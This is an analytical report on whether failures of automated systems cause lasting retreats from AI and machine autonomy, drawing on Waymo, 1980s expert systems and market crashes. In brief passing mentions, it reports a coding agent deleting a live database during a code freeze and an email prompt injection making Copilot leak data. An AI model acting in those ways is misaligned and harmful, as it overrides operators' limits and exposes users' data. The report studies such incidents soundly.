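# Do incidents cause lasting retreats from AI autonomy or only brief pauses?

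## What is being asked and how a retreat is measured

Many automated systems act for long stretches without a person approving each step. Trading programs place orders, driverless taxis carry passengers, and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by using software tools) edit code and send email. When such a system fails in public, the company that runs it or the agency that regulates it often limits what it can do on its own. For example, on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways after several of them drove into a construction zone, and Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

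Such steps might slow the growth of autonomy for years, or they might only interrupt it. The difference matters for AI forecasts, which often extend a growth curve. Growth that slows after each serious failure would lead to a quite different level of autonomy than growth that stalls for a few weeks and then continues as before.

### Terms

*Autonomy* means how much a system may do, and for how long, without a person approving or supervising each step. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it similarly: an agent with high autonomy decides and executes on its own, while one with low autonomy pauses often for approval. Breadth and duration can change separately. For example, a driverless taxi that loses access to freeways can still drive all day on city streets.

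An *incident* here is a failure in real use, or a near miss, that becomes known and that people attribute at least partly to the automated system. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025 and used the term for events that caused harm or could have done so. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, also includes both harm and "near harm". The OECD's incident monitor classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) presents both the database's and the OECD's definitions.

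To count as an incident, a failure must be known, since people don't pull back a system over a failure they haven't noticed. It must also happen in real use, which rules out most laboratory demonstrations. One incident occurred in July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on code changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant leak data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records both events but codes the second as a demonstrated capability because no source documented harm to a customer. A *warning shot* is an incident serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not itself catastrophic.

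A *pullback* is any reduction in a system's autonomy or use after a failure, however long it lasts. One form is *human approval*, a rule that a person must agree to a system's action before it takes effect. A pullback is a *pause* if autonomy later returns to its earlier path. It is a *lasting retreat* if autonomy remains below that path for years, either because its level stays lower or because it grows more slowly.

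A retreat is measured against the path autonomy was on before the incident. Suppose a system's autonomy was doubling every year, and two years after an incident it is back at its level from the day before. It is then at a quarter of where it would have been, though most people would say it had recovered.

Whether a pullback looks like a pause or a lasting retreat can also depend on when someone judges it. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into closed construction zones, and resumed them in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In August that looked like a pause. By mid-November the same kind of fault had led California to ban Waymo from its freeways, the second freeway halt of the year according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban has no end date. It lifts when Waymo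 satisfies the DMV that it has fixed the problem, and until then nobody can say whether this is a pause or a lasting retreat.

### Ability, permission and use

An incident can slow growth in what AI systems can do, what they are allowed to do, or how widely people use them. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by six employees of the oil company ExxonMobil, scores each agent separately on the first two. The capability score runs from C1, a model that recognises patterns when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. The permission score runs from A1, where a person starts every bounded task by hand, to A5, where people write the policies and the agent decides everything within them. At A3, the agent carries out whole workflows, but a person must approve its actions, be able to undo them, or have some other way to limit the damage.

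Capability sets only the upper limit on permission, so an organisation can lower an agent's permission score without changing its capability score. Zheng and colleagues describe a data-engineering agent, already in service, that the company deliberately keeps below the level its ability would allow. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) had argued for a similar separation a year earlier in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which treats autonomy as a design decision and ranks it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

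A ban or an approval rule immediately limits what an AI system is allowed to do, but it reduces what the system is able to do only slowly, if at all, through lost data, lost revenue or departing staff. For example, after Waymo stopped selling freeway rides, it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

People often give AI models less autonomy than the models can handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. Stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic read the smooth growth, without a jump at each new model, as a sign of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could already handle more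 autonomy than people were giving them. The evidence comes from one company's product, and the length of a stretch is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a better model may finish the same work sooner.

If the overhang is real, it changes the effect of a pullback. What a system does unsupervised is limited by its ability, its permission, or what people ask of it, whichever is lowest. Cutting the permitted run from five hours to two changes almost nothing when hardly anyone lets the agent run for more than 45 minutes. If ability keeps growing during a ban, permission can jump on the day the ban ends. That is probably the best reason to expect catch-up after a pause.

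When a company responds to an incident by requiring human approval, the announcement alone doesn't show how much the agent's autonomy has fallen. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that an agent has more autonomy than the policy states if reviewers approve its proposals as a formality. It recommends checking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch bad proposals planted by testers. Anthropic's data suggest that approval rules can also loosen as users gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but new users turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they have changed how they supervise but may not have stopped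 supervising.

Outsiders can see use most easily because it is counted in miles, sessions or customers, but these counts can mislead. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in companies, concludes that adoption is only the beginning of deployment, since firms go on learning where the tool belongs in their work. After an incident, the number of adopters might keep rising while each adopter delegates less to AI.

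### How much time a pullback costs

*Delay* is how much later a given level of autonomy arrives than it would have without the incident. It puts very different pullbacks on one scale. Suppose some measure of autonomy, such as driverless miles or the longest unattended run, grows exponentially:

A(t) = A0·e^(gt)

Here A0 is the starting level, t is time and g is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/g, so a doubling time of 12 months means g is about 0.69 per year.

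The first case is a full stop, in which everything halts for a time d and then resumes from where it left off, at the old rate and with no catch-up. This shifts the whole curve to the right by d, so a three-week stop delays every later milestone by three weeks, whatever the growth rate.

A *level loss* is a one-time drop in autonomy or use, after which growth continues at the old rate. If the drop removes a fraction x, the new path is (1−x)·A0·e^(gt). To reach any given level, the system has to grow by an extra factor of 1/(1−x), and that takes

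delay = −ln(1−x)/g

For a permanent cut of 20%, −ln 0.8 is 0.223. Dividing by the growth rate of 0.69 per year gives a delay of 0.32 years, or about four months. A permanent halving delays milestones by one doubling time, here a year. The delay is the same for near and distant milestones, but it is shorter when growth is faster. With a doubling time of four months, the same 20% cut causes a delay of little more than one month.

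A *slope loss* is a lower growth rate after the incident. A K-fold increase takes ln K/g at the old rate and ln K/g′ at the new one, so

delay = ln K·(1/g′ − 1/g)

If the doubling time lengthens from 12 months to 18, an eightfold rise, which is three doublings, takes 54 months instead of 36. That is a delay of 18 months. A 64-fold rise arrives 36 months late. The delay keeps growing for as long as the slower rate lasts, so even a modest slope loss eventually causes a longer delay than a large level loss. The slower rate causes the same delay as the halving above after two doublings, which take three years.

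Slow periods usually end. If growth runs at g′ for a time T and then returns to g, the delay settles at (1 − g′/g)·T, so one year at the 18-month pace causes a four-month delay. For a full stop, g′ is zero and the delay is T.

A short, total, well-publicised ban can matter less than a small rule change that slightly slows every later expansion. A history that records only how long the ban lasted leaves out this slowdown, which is the more important measure.

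Strictly speaking, a three-week stop with no catch-up is a small level loss, because the system stays about 4% below its old path. A gap that small would rarely be detectable in data on real systems, so it seems reasonable to call such a stop a pause. The exponential form is also a simplification. It cannot hold for a share, such as the percentage of actions that run without approval, because a share has to level off before 100%. When growth comes in steps, for example when a regulator grants permits city by city, the delay to any one step can be much longer or shorter than the formulas give.

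### Why real cases are hard to read

Every formula above compares the actual path with the one autonomy would have followed without the incident. Nobody observes that second path, so a dip with another cause is easy to mistake for a retreat. The longest Claude Code runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic guessed that this happened because the number of users had doubled by mid-February and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If a famous agent failure had happened in mid-January, the dip would have looked like a retreat.

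Incidents also tend to happen when use is growing fast, because there is more use to go wrong. Very fast growth rarely lasts, so growth would often have slowed somewhat even without an incident. Comparing growth before and after the incident attributes the whole slowdown to it.

Incidents can coincide with other causes of a change in the data. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, searched for abrupt shifts in the number of collisions that companies testing autonomous vehicles must report to California's DMV. They think a shift in April 2020 likely reflects changes in testing during the pandemic, and they suggest that another, in August 2023, reflects the suspension of Cruise, a rival of Waymo. But the incident that drove Cruise from the market happened in October 2023, two months after the shift. The dates match poorly even though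 reporting is mandatory and there is an obvious candidate for the cause.

A retreat can also be offset by *displacement*, which is activity moving from a firm, country or product that has stopped to one that has not. If a firm with 30% of an industry's activity shuts down and two thirds of its customers go to rivals, the firm's activity falls to zero but the industry's total falls by only 10%. If the industry's activity doubles every 12 months, that is a delay of about two months, compared with six months if there were no displacement.

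Displacement also makes a delay fall unevenly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the choice between releasing an AI model for anyone to download and holding it back, argues that sophisticated actors often have other ways to get the capability. Defenders with little money often do not, so a restriction can delay them more than the people it targets. In the extreme case, no single operator can halt the technology's use. Uber suspended all its autonomous driving at once after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with the tools for making deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people), which users had copied thousands of times before any authority could act.

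The incidents people remember are a selective sample. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reviewed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 and found 48 with a public response, which in most cases meant that the developer or operator had at least acknowledged the event. Editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so 48 is an undercount, but even among incidents added since then, only 5.8% had a response. These figures don't measure pullbacks directly, because acknowledging an incident is a much smaller step than restricting a system, and companies can restrict a system without telling anyone. They do suggest that a recorded AI failure usually draws little or no public response.

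A list of famous retreats includes only failures that had dramatic consequences. Because it leaves out failures after which nothing changed, it makes incidents seem to have more effect than they do. It also leaves out gradual slowdowns that have no event to name them after. These are slope losses, which by the arithmetic above may be the larger ones.

### What incident databases count

A complete count of incidents would be a better starting point than a list of famous ones, and several organisations have tried to compile one. The AI Incident Database began in 2018 and opened to the public in 2020 (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). Anyone can submit a news report through a web form. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one incident, which may have one article attached or 58. A similar repository, AIAAIC, started in 2019.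 Its contributors screen press reports for relevance, impact, credibility and volume before publishing an entry. The OECD's monitor crawls the web for news stories and classifies them.

All three therefore begin with what journalists chose to cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, lists among its limitations that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent those involving large, English-speaking companies. Relying on news coverage also favours acute and alarming events over harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes this bias in its own sample of incidents involving children.

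Even if those gaps never changed, a count of reported incidents would not give the rate of harm per use. The count is the product of harmful events per unit of use, the amount of use, and the chance that a harmful event reaches the database. If use doubles in a year while harm per use falls by a quarter, reports rise by half even though the system has become safer.

Abraham and colleagues tested how much this matters in California, where companies that test autonomous vehicles must report each collision to the DMV within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. The state therefore has both a reliable count and a measure of use. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database never recorded more than four such incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series were barely correlated (0.123), and allowing for late reporting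 raised the correlation only to 0.199. The DMV's series shifted in August 2023, but the database's series, which is based on news reports, did not. The database's count was flat, and dividing it by miles driven gave a falling rate, although the fall was not statistically significant.

In the same paper's data, reported autonomous-vehicle incidents spiked after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the Uber death in 2018, and returned to baseline within 6 to 12 months each time. The series measures news reports of incidents, not how much the cars were allowed to do, so it doesn't show that pullbacks last less than a year.

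AI in general has no equivalent of the DMV's mileage data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI systems, tries to create one by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage, and finds that usage is rising substantially faster. Usage still rose faster in extensive sensitivity tests. The size of the gap means little, because the incident index combines actual harms with blocked attempts at misuse and lawsuits, and the usage index relies on consumer products although the report is mainly about agents inside companies.

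Kumar and colleagues built the registry that most closely matches the subject of autonomy, and it shows how misleading even a careful collection can be. They searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates, and kept 487 records, each with a supporting quotation. Then they took the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself had acted and sorted them by how much freedom the system had. Real harm, as opposed to a demonstrated weakness, appeared in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for agents that needed human approval, 24% for partly autonomous agents, and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

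The registry does not support the strong case for human approval that these figures seem to make. Researchers and vendors nearly always publish weaknesses before anyone is harmed, while news of failures in the field nearly always involves a victim. Of the 25 records for agents under human approval, 23 came from researchers and vendors, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalogue to give each group the same mix of sources, the four shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and the gradient mostly disappeared. The adjusted figures are shaky too, because there are so few field failures among the approval-gated agents. There is also no count of how many agents were running at each level. People seldom report a control that worked, so a registry will include cases in which human approval failed and almost none in which it stopped something.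 Finding out whether restoring approval after an incident makes a system safer, or only slower, requires histories that follow one system from its failure to whatever its operators let it do next.

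## Expert systems, abandoned without an accident

In the 1980s companies built thousands of *expert systems*, programs meant to do work that had needed a specialist, such as diagnosing a fault or assessing a loan. Within a few years they had stopped using most of the early ones, without an accident prompting them or a regulator ordering them to. Incident databases would have included almost none of these cases, and they also leave out the AI agents that companies now drop over cost or quality. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, surveyed practitioners partly to find cases that never reached the news.

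### How an expert system works

An expert system consists mainly of a list of if-then rules and an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to the facts of a case. A programmer called a knowledge engineer writes the rules after interviewing specialists. The Computer History Museum has a rule from a program that diagnosed faults in cookers. In simplified form, if the temperature is wrong at a certain cooling spray, the air signals to and from its controller are correct, and its valve is not open, then the valve is faulty.

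One rule does little alone. The engine chains rules, so that the result of one satisfies the conditions of another. Here is a made-up set for checking a computer order:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller to run it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no place yet and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no place yet and no cabinet has a free slot, add a cabinet.

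If a customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet already full of other parts, only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. The controller has nowhere to go, so rule 3 applies and the engine adds a cabinet. Now there is a free slot, so rule 2 applies and the engine puts the controller in it. No rule applies after that, so the engine stops, having followed a sequence of steps that nobody wrote down in advance.

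The example also shows the weakness. The engine uses only what is in its rules, so if the manufacturer starts selling a drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 will keep adding a separate one until somebody finds the rule and adds a condition to it.

### XCON

The best-known expert system configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the program, later known as XCON, when it had 772 rules. A typical order for one of DEC's VAX computers contained about 90 components. XCON added any that were missing and drew diagrams that technicians used to assemble the machine. It applied rules about 1,056 times per order, with no person approving the steps in between. In late 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After the developers corrected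 the rules, XCON configured all 50 orders correctly.

By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that DEC's own figure was more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system combined.

DEC kept changing its products, so it had to keep changing XCON's rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, counted 6,200 rules, eight times as many as in 1980, and about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change. One reason may be that even in 1980, according to McDermott's paper, any given rule could follow about three others and lead to about three more, so editing one rule could alter what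 happened along many paths. DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. Even at a generous estimate of $100,000 a year each, they would have cost about $6 million, far less than the systems saved. The upkeep was much harder to justify for a company whose expert system saved a few hundred thousand dollars, and most companies were closer to that position. They had bought the software to depend less on scarce experts, but found that they had to hire scarce specialists to maintain it.

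### The boom and the fall

Senator (2026) reports in *Implications for AI Research* that estimates of investment in expert systems are typically around $1 billion for 1985 alone. In 1987 the consultancy Butler Cox called expert systems a major step forward in software and told its clients they had only a limited time to gain an advantage from them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, promising Congress direct military uses for AI, with self-driving vehicles as a test case.

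Some researchers expected trouble. At a 1984 conference panel, Yale professor Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built XCON) described a worst case in which the military programme collapsed, start-ups failed and AI funding disappeared within five years. People were already calling this prospect an "AI winter".

The first market to collapse was for Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. Wikipedia dates the collapse to 1987. Senator attributes it to competition from general-purpose workstations, made by companies such as Sun, which had many more customers and improved faster than Lisp machines. Expert systems could run on these cheaper workstations, so the failure of the Lisp vendors did not by itself take any decisions away from computers.

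DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987, and new AI spending under the initiative stopped in 1988. Several projects had disappointed, but the Reagan administration was also cutting budgets, so the cuts can't all be attributed to disappointment with the technology. The agency shifted its funding towards high-performance computing. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. However, attendance reflects the activity of researchers and exhibitors better than it reflects the use of expert systems in offices and factories.

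Counting companies gives a less clear picture. Senator names four leading specialists (Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp) and notes that none exists today. But buyers acquired Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999, Teknowledge lasted until at least 2007, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. These dates are too late and too scattered to indicate a crash in the late 1980s.

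Sales figures from the time show growth. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated that US vendors earned about $67.5 million from tools for building expert systems in 1988 and about $80.5 million in 1989. Income from mainframe tools doubled from $11 million to $22 million, while income from the cheapest tools for personal computers fell by two fifths. The newsletter concluded that the AI winter was over.

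These numbers may be unreliable. The newsletter's readers worked with expert systems, it called its own method "less than scientific", and its forecasts had been too high. It had expected vendors to sell 400 mainframe tools in 1989, and they sold about 237. Still, it reported that customers were moving from Lisp products to tools that ran on the computers they already owned, and this account is believable because it includes bad news for many of the vendors the newsletter covered. Part of the apparent collapse was therefore what this report calls displacement.

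### What happened to the systems themselves

Vendors' tool sales don't show how many systems companies kept using. For *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) took a catalogue of commercial expert systems compiled in 1987, located an important subset of them by telephone and collected detailed information on each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

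If the losses were spread evenly over the five years, about a fifth of the remaining systems disappeared each year. It is hard to judge whether that is a lot without the survival rate of ordinary business software from the same period. The sample probably makes expert systems as a whole look more successful than they were, because a catalogue of commercial applications leaves out the many prototypes that never went into service. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature for working systems and found few reports of any, although many organisations had built prototypes earlier in the decade.

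Gill found that many systems were short-lived for reasons other than technical or economic failure, and the most important seemed to be managerial. Users didn't accept the system, its developers left, the company handled the move from development to maintenance badly, or its priorities changed. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* (2018) describes a bank that quietly shelved a system for mortgage lending decisions because using it would have meant moving the work from six regional centres to the branches and redeploying many of the centres' staff.

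Senator's explanation is more technical. Expert systems were unreliable at the edge of their knowledge, could not learn, handled uncertain information badly and cost a lot to maintain. He adds that they often automated only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes little of a doctor's time, so automating it saved little time.

The two accounts are largely compatible. A program that cannot learn needs people to update it for as long as it runs. When the one developer who understands the rules leaves, the system gradually goes out of date and users stop trusting it. A manager interviewed by telephone could truthfully call this a staffing problem, but it was so damaging because of how the technology was designed.

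### What survived

Some rule-based systems did well for years, and their histories show something that a count of survivors leaves out. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight systems that they had helped to build at Nokia from 1986 onwards. At least three had ended by 1997. Others survived, but with much of the automation gone:

- A design tool for radio circuits was meant to generate designs from rules collected from experienced engineers. Keeping the rules up to date proved too difficult, and only the graphical interface remained in use.
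- A project-planning tool was meant to automate planning. Its developers shifted their effort to displaying plans on screen, and users mostly scheduled tasks by hand even though the program could do it for them.

Both products survived with less autonomy. The third of systems that Gill found had survived may include some like these. If so, less than a third kept full autonomy.

Automated decisions held up better where the rules were already written down. MATIAS, one of the Nokia systems, analysed farm loan applications for a Finnish bank using a few thousand rules, most of which codified existing loan policies and state regulations. It was still listed as in production use in 2002, though with a question mark. DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges, handled several hundred deliveries before Nokia retired it around 1997, when the fixed-exchange business shrank. At Barclaycard, a fraud-detection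 system identified 11 frauds in its first seven days.

The basic technique also spread under other names. In the 1990s, vendors sold their 1980s expert systems as "business logic". Rules also became central to network security, and Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. Neuron Data, which made Nexpert Object, one of the leading tools of the late 1980s, became Blaze Software. Its rules engine now belongs to FICO, the credit-scoring company, which sells it to banks and insurers for decisions such as approving loans.

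It is unclear how common this was. *Understanding the factors important to expert systems success* reports that staff at the chemicals company DuPont put more than 1,200 expert systems into service from 1986 on, though Nurminen and colleagues note that most of those studied were very small and built by a single developer. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found very little use, often in routine roles. The survey is probably the better guide to a typical company, because DuPont was an enthusiastic adopter and its total counts systems installed rather than systems still running.

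The term "expert system" faded, but its decline is only a rough guide to whether people stopped using the systems. In 1990 Cutter Information Corp. predicted that almost everyone would soon say "knowledge-based systems" instead, because only a minority of the programs had ever played the role of an expert. At a conference on AI applications in actual use, "expert" appeared in eight of 21 titles in 1991, one of 19 in 1992 and five of 16 in 1993, although working systems didn't vanish in 1992 and come back a year later.

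On balance, companies retreated mainly from a product category and from the ambition of having software replace a specialist's judgement. They kept automating decisions that they could write down as policy. Nobody seems to have counted those decisions across the period, so rule-based automation as a whole may have grown throughout the AI winter.

### A lasting retreat or a better method?

One view is that nothing was really lost, because a better method replaced an inferior one. This is clearly true of Lisp machines, which gave way to cheaper computers that could do the same work. It is also true of language processing, where programs that learned statistical patterns from large collections of text had replaced handwritten rules by about 1992.

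It fits the rest of the story less well because the dates don't match. Companies abandoned most of the systems in Gill's sample between 1987 and 1992, but neural networks, the method behind today's AI, remained marginal until the 2010s. A bank or factory that gave up its expert system in 1990 usually had no learned system to replace it with. The managers in Gill's study described losing staff and having reluctant users, not finding a better product.

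By this report's definition, the retreat from automating specialist judgement was lasting, at roughly two decades. Its size depends on the path used for comparison. Wall Street had expected a $4 billion market, but the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller, so much of the "earlier path" was a forecast that actual use had never followed. Given how quickly the cost of maintaining rules grew, expert systems would probably have levelled off even if investors had stayed patient.

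The winter may also have helped the methods that came later. Grants became harder to get, which should have slowed research, but the loss of faith in rule-based systems also left room for statistical methods, neural networks and new kinds of robots. The slump wasn't worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It isn't clear whether the winter delayed modern AI at all.

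Because no single incident set off the decline, the case can't show how people react to one or how long the reaction lasts. It does supply a baseline for judging pullbacks that follow an accident. Gill's sample lost about a fifth of its systems a year to staff turnover, user resistance and changing priorities, so some companies that drop an automated system after a crash would have dropped it anyway.

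## Automated trading and the limits imposed after crashes

If incidents slow the growth of autonomy, the effect should be easier to see in automated trading than in expert systems. Investigators can date some trading failures to the minute, and regulators responded to them with written rules. Companies gave up expert systems gradually, and no single failure caused this.

### October 1987

Portfolio insurance let a pension fund limit its losses without buying an insurance policy. A provider used a computer model to set the split between shares and cash at each level of the market, with less in shares as prices fell. To change the split quickly, most providers sold stock index futures, contracts that track a whole index such as the S&P 500, instead of the fund's shares. Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987) explained that if prices kept falling, the profit on the futures offset part of the loss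 on the shares.

Portfolio insurance worked for one fund, whose sales were too small to move the market. It was much riskier when many funds used it at once, because each fund's selling lowered prices and triggered more selling by the others. Fortune put the insured assets at perhaps $60 billion, up from about $15 billion two years earlier. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady commission, estimated $60–90 billion. It found that a typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market.

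By the close on Friday 16 October 1987, the market had fallen about 10% in three days. Under their models, the insurers should therefore have sold at least $12 billion (20% of $60 billion), but they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday they sold futures worth about $4 billion, over 40% of the volume excluding floor traders, and three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between the two markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling from Chicago to New York. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day, and the insurers had still sold only a small fraction of what their models required.

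Investigators disagreed about how much of the crash this explains. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC (1988), which regulates futures, thought such a cascade could cause at most a brief realignment of futures and share prices. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* attributes a smaller share of the selling in S&P 500 futures to the insurers, 12 to 24%. But even a small amount of insured assets can matter if other traders mistake mechanical selling for bad news. Jacobs (1997), in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, cites a model by Gennotte and Leland in which insured assets worth 5% of the market could set off a 30% fall if nobody knew the insurers' plans, but only a 1% fall if everybody did.

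The first restriction came the next morning, when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) barred brokers from using its automated order system for index arbitrage on their own account. The ban probably made the crash worse. Arbitrageurs would normally have bought the futures, which were now far cheaper than the shares. S&P 500 futures fell 27% between 10:00 and 12:15, and the task force thought the absence of these buyers had contributed greatly.

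Portfolio insurance nearly disappeared, although no regulator banned it. Many funds couldn't sell in time and lost more than the method was supposed to allow. Within days of the crash, the Los Angeles Times' *Riding Out Stock Fluctuations* reported that pension funds might become more sceptical of the technique. John O'Brien, whose firm had pioneered the method, later called the aftermath a very difficult time. In 1992 the firm launched a replacement that protected investors through exchange-traded shares. It hoped for $2 billion of initial subscriptions, got $1 billion, and didn't renew the product when its three-year term ended.

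The retreat from portfolio insurance lasted, but funds still wanted protection against market falls, and part of the activity moved to banks and other funds. Jacobs describes funds moving to put options, which pay out if the market falls, and to "collars", which pay for the put by giving up gains above a certain level. By some estimates, collars covered as much as $25 billion of shares in 1991. But a bank that sells a put usually protects itself by selling futures as prices fall, as portfolio insurers had done. In *Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance*, he warned that such deals could again cause mechanical selling, and that nobody knew how large they were because they were private. In *The Crash of 1987*, Bookstaber (2017), who had been at the centre of the crash, still saw strategies in use that responded to price moves in a similar way.

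### Circuit breakers and the NYSE's curbs

The task force proposed putting one agency in charge of issues that cut across the stock and futures markets, and introducing *circuit breakers*, automatic trading halts across all the linked markets. The economist Litan notes that Congress took no action. A working group of regulators took up the halts, and Gould (1988) presented the group's case for them to Congress, describing them as a way to reduce danger to the whole financial system. The exchanges adopted them in October 1988. Trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

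The current version measures falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The NYSE's own curbs targeted certain kinds of *program trading*, which means buying or selling at least 15 different stocks worth a total of $1 million or more at once. After another sharp fall in October 1989 renewed public anger at program trading, the exchange began publishing figures on it weekly instead of monthly, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Now Reports Program Trades Weekly*. Under a rule added in 1990, if the Dow fell 50 points from the previous close, index arbitrageurs could sell only at a price above the last different price, and if it rose 50 points, they could buy only at a price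 below it. Their programs could still trade, but they could no longer push prices further in the same direction.

As the Dow rose, 50 points became a trivial move, so the exchange changed the trigger to about 2% in 1999. It repealed the curbs in November 2007, when program trading was several times more common than it had been when the curbs began.

### 6 May 2010

The next famous crash, on 6 May 2010, lasted about half an hour. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points and that the crash briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published preliminary findings within two weeks and final ones on 30 September, both listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

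U.S. regulators traced the May 2010 flash crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, electronically traded S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's one earlier sale of that size took five hours, according to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, because the program took account of price and time and people did some of the trading by hand. In May 2010 the company set the program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

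That setting created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, were among the first buyers. As they resold contracts to one another, volume rose, so the mutual fund's program sold faster even though few new investors wanted to buy. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45 p.m., waiting buy orders had fallen to under 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover.

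Individual shares were still falling. Many firms' programs had stopped when they hit their own safety limits, and staff had to decide whether to restart them in a market they didn't understand. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, some firms offered worse prices, some stopped buying altogether, and some went back to manual trading but could cover only a few securities. With so few buyers left, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m. Retreating from automation was sensible for each firm, but it caused part of the damage that afternoon because there weren't enough people to take over.

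*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, cites a June 2010 survey in which more than 80% of US retail advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash. Using data on every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, the paper identifies 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on their trading volume and their habit of returning to a small position. Their share of trading fell from 34.2% over the first three days to 28.6% on the day of the crash, but they traded more in absolute terms because total volume more than doubled. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts.

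The relation between high-frequency traders' positions and price changes stayed the same during the 2010 flash crash. So they had not suddenly changed strategy, but they had also never been able to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. Just before the trading pause, as prices fell steeply, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted the official account that the mutual fund's sale had set off the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

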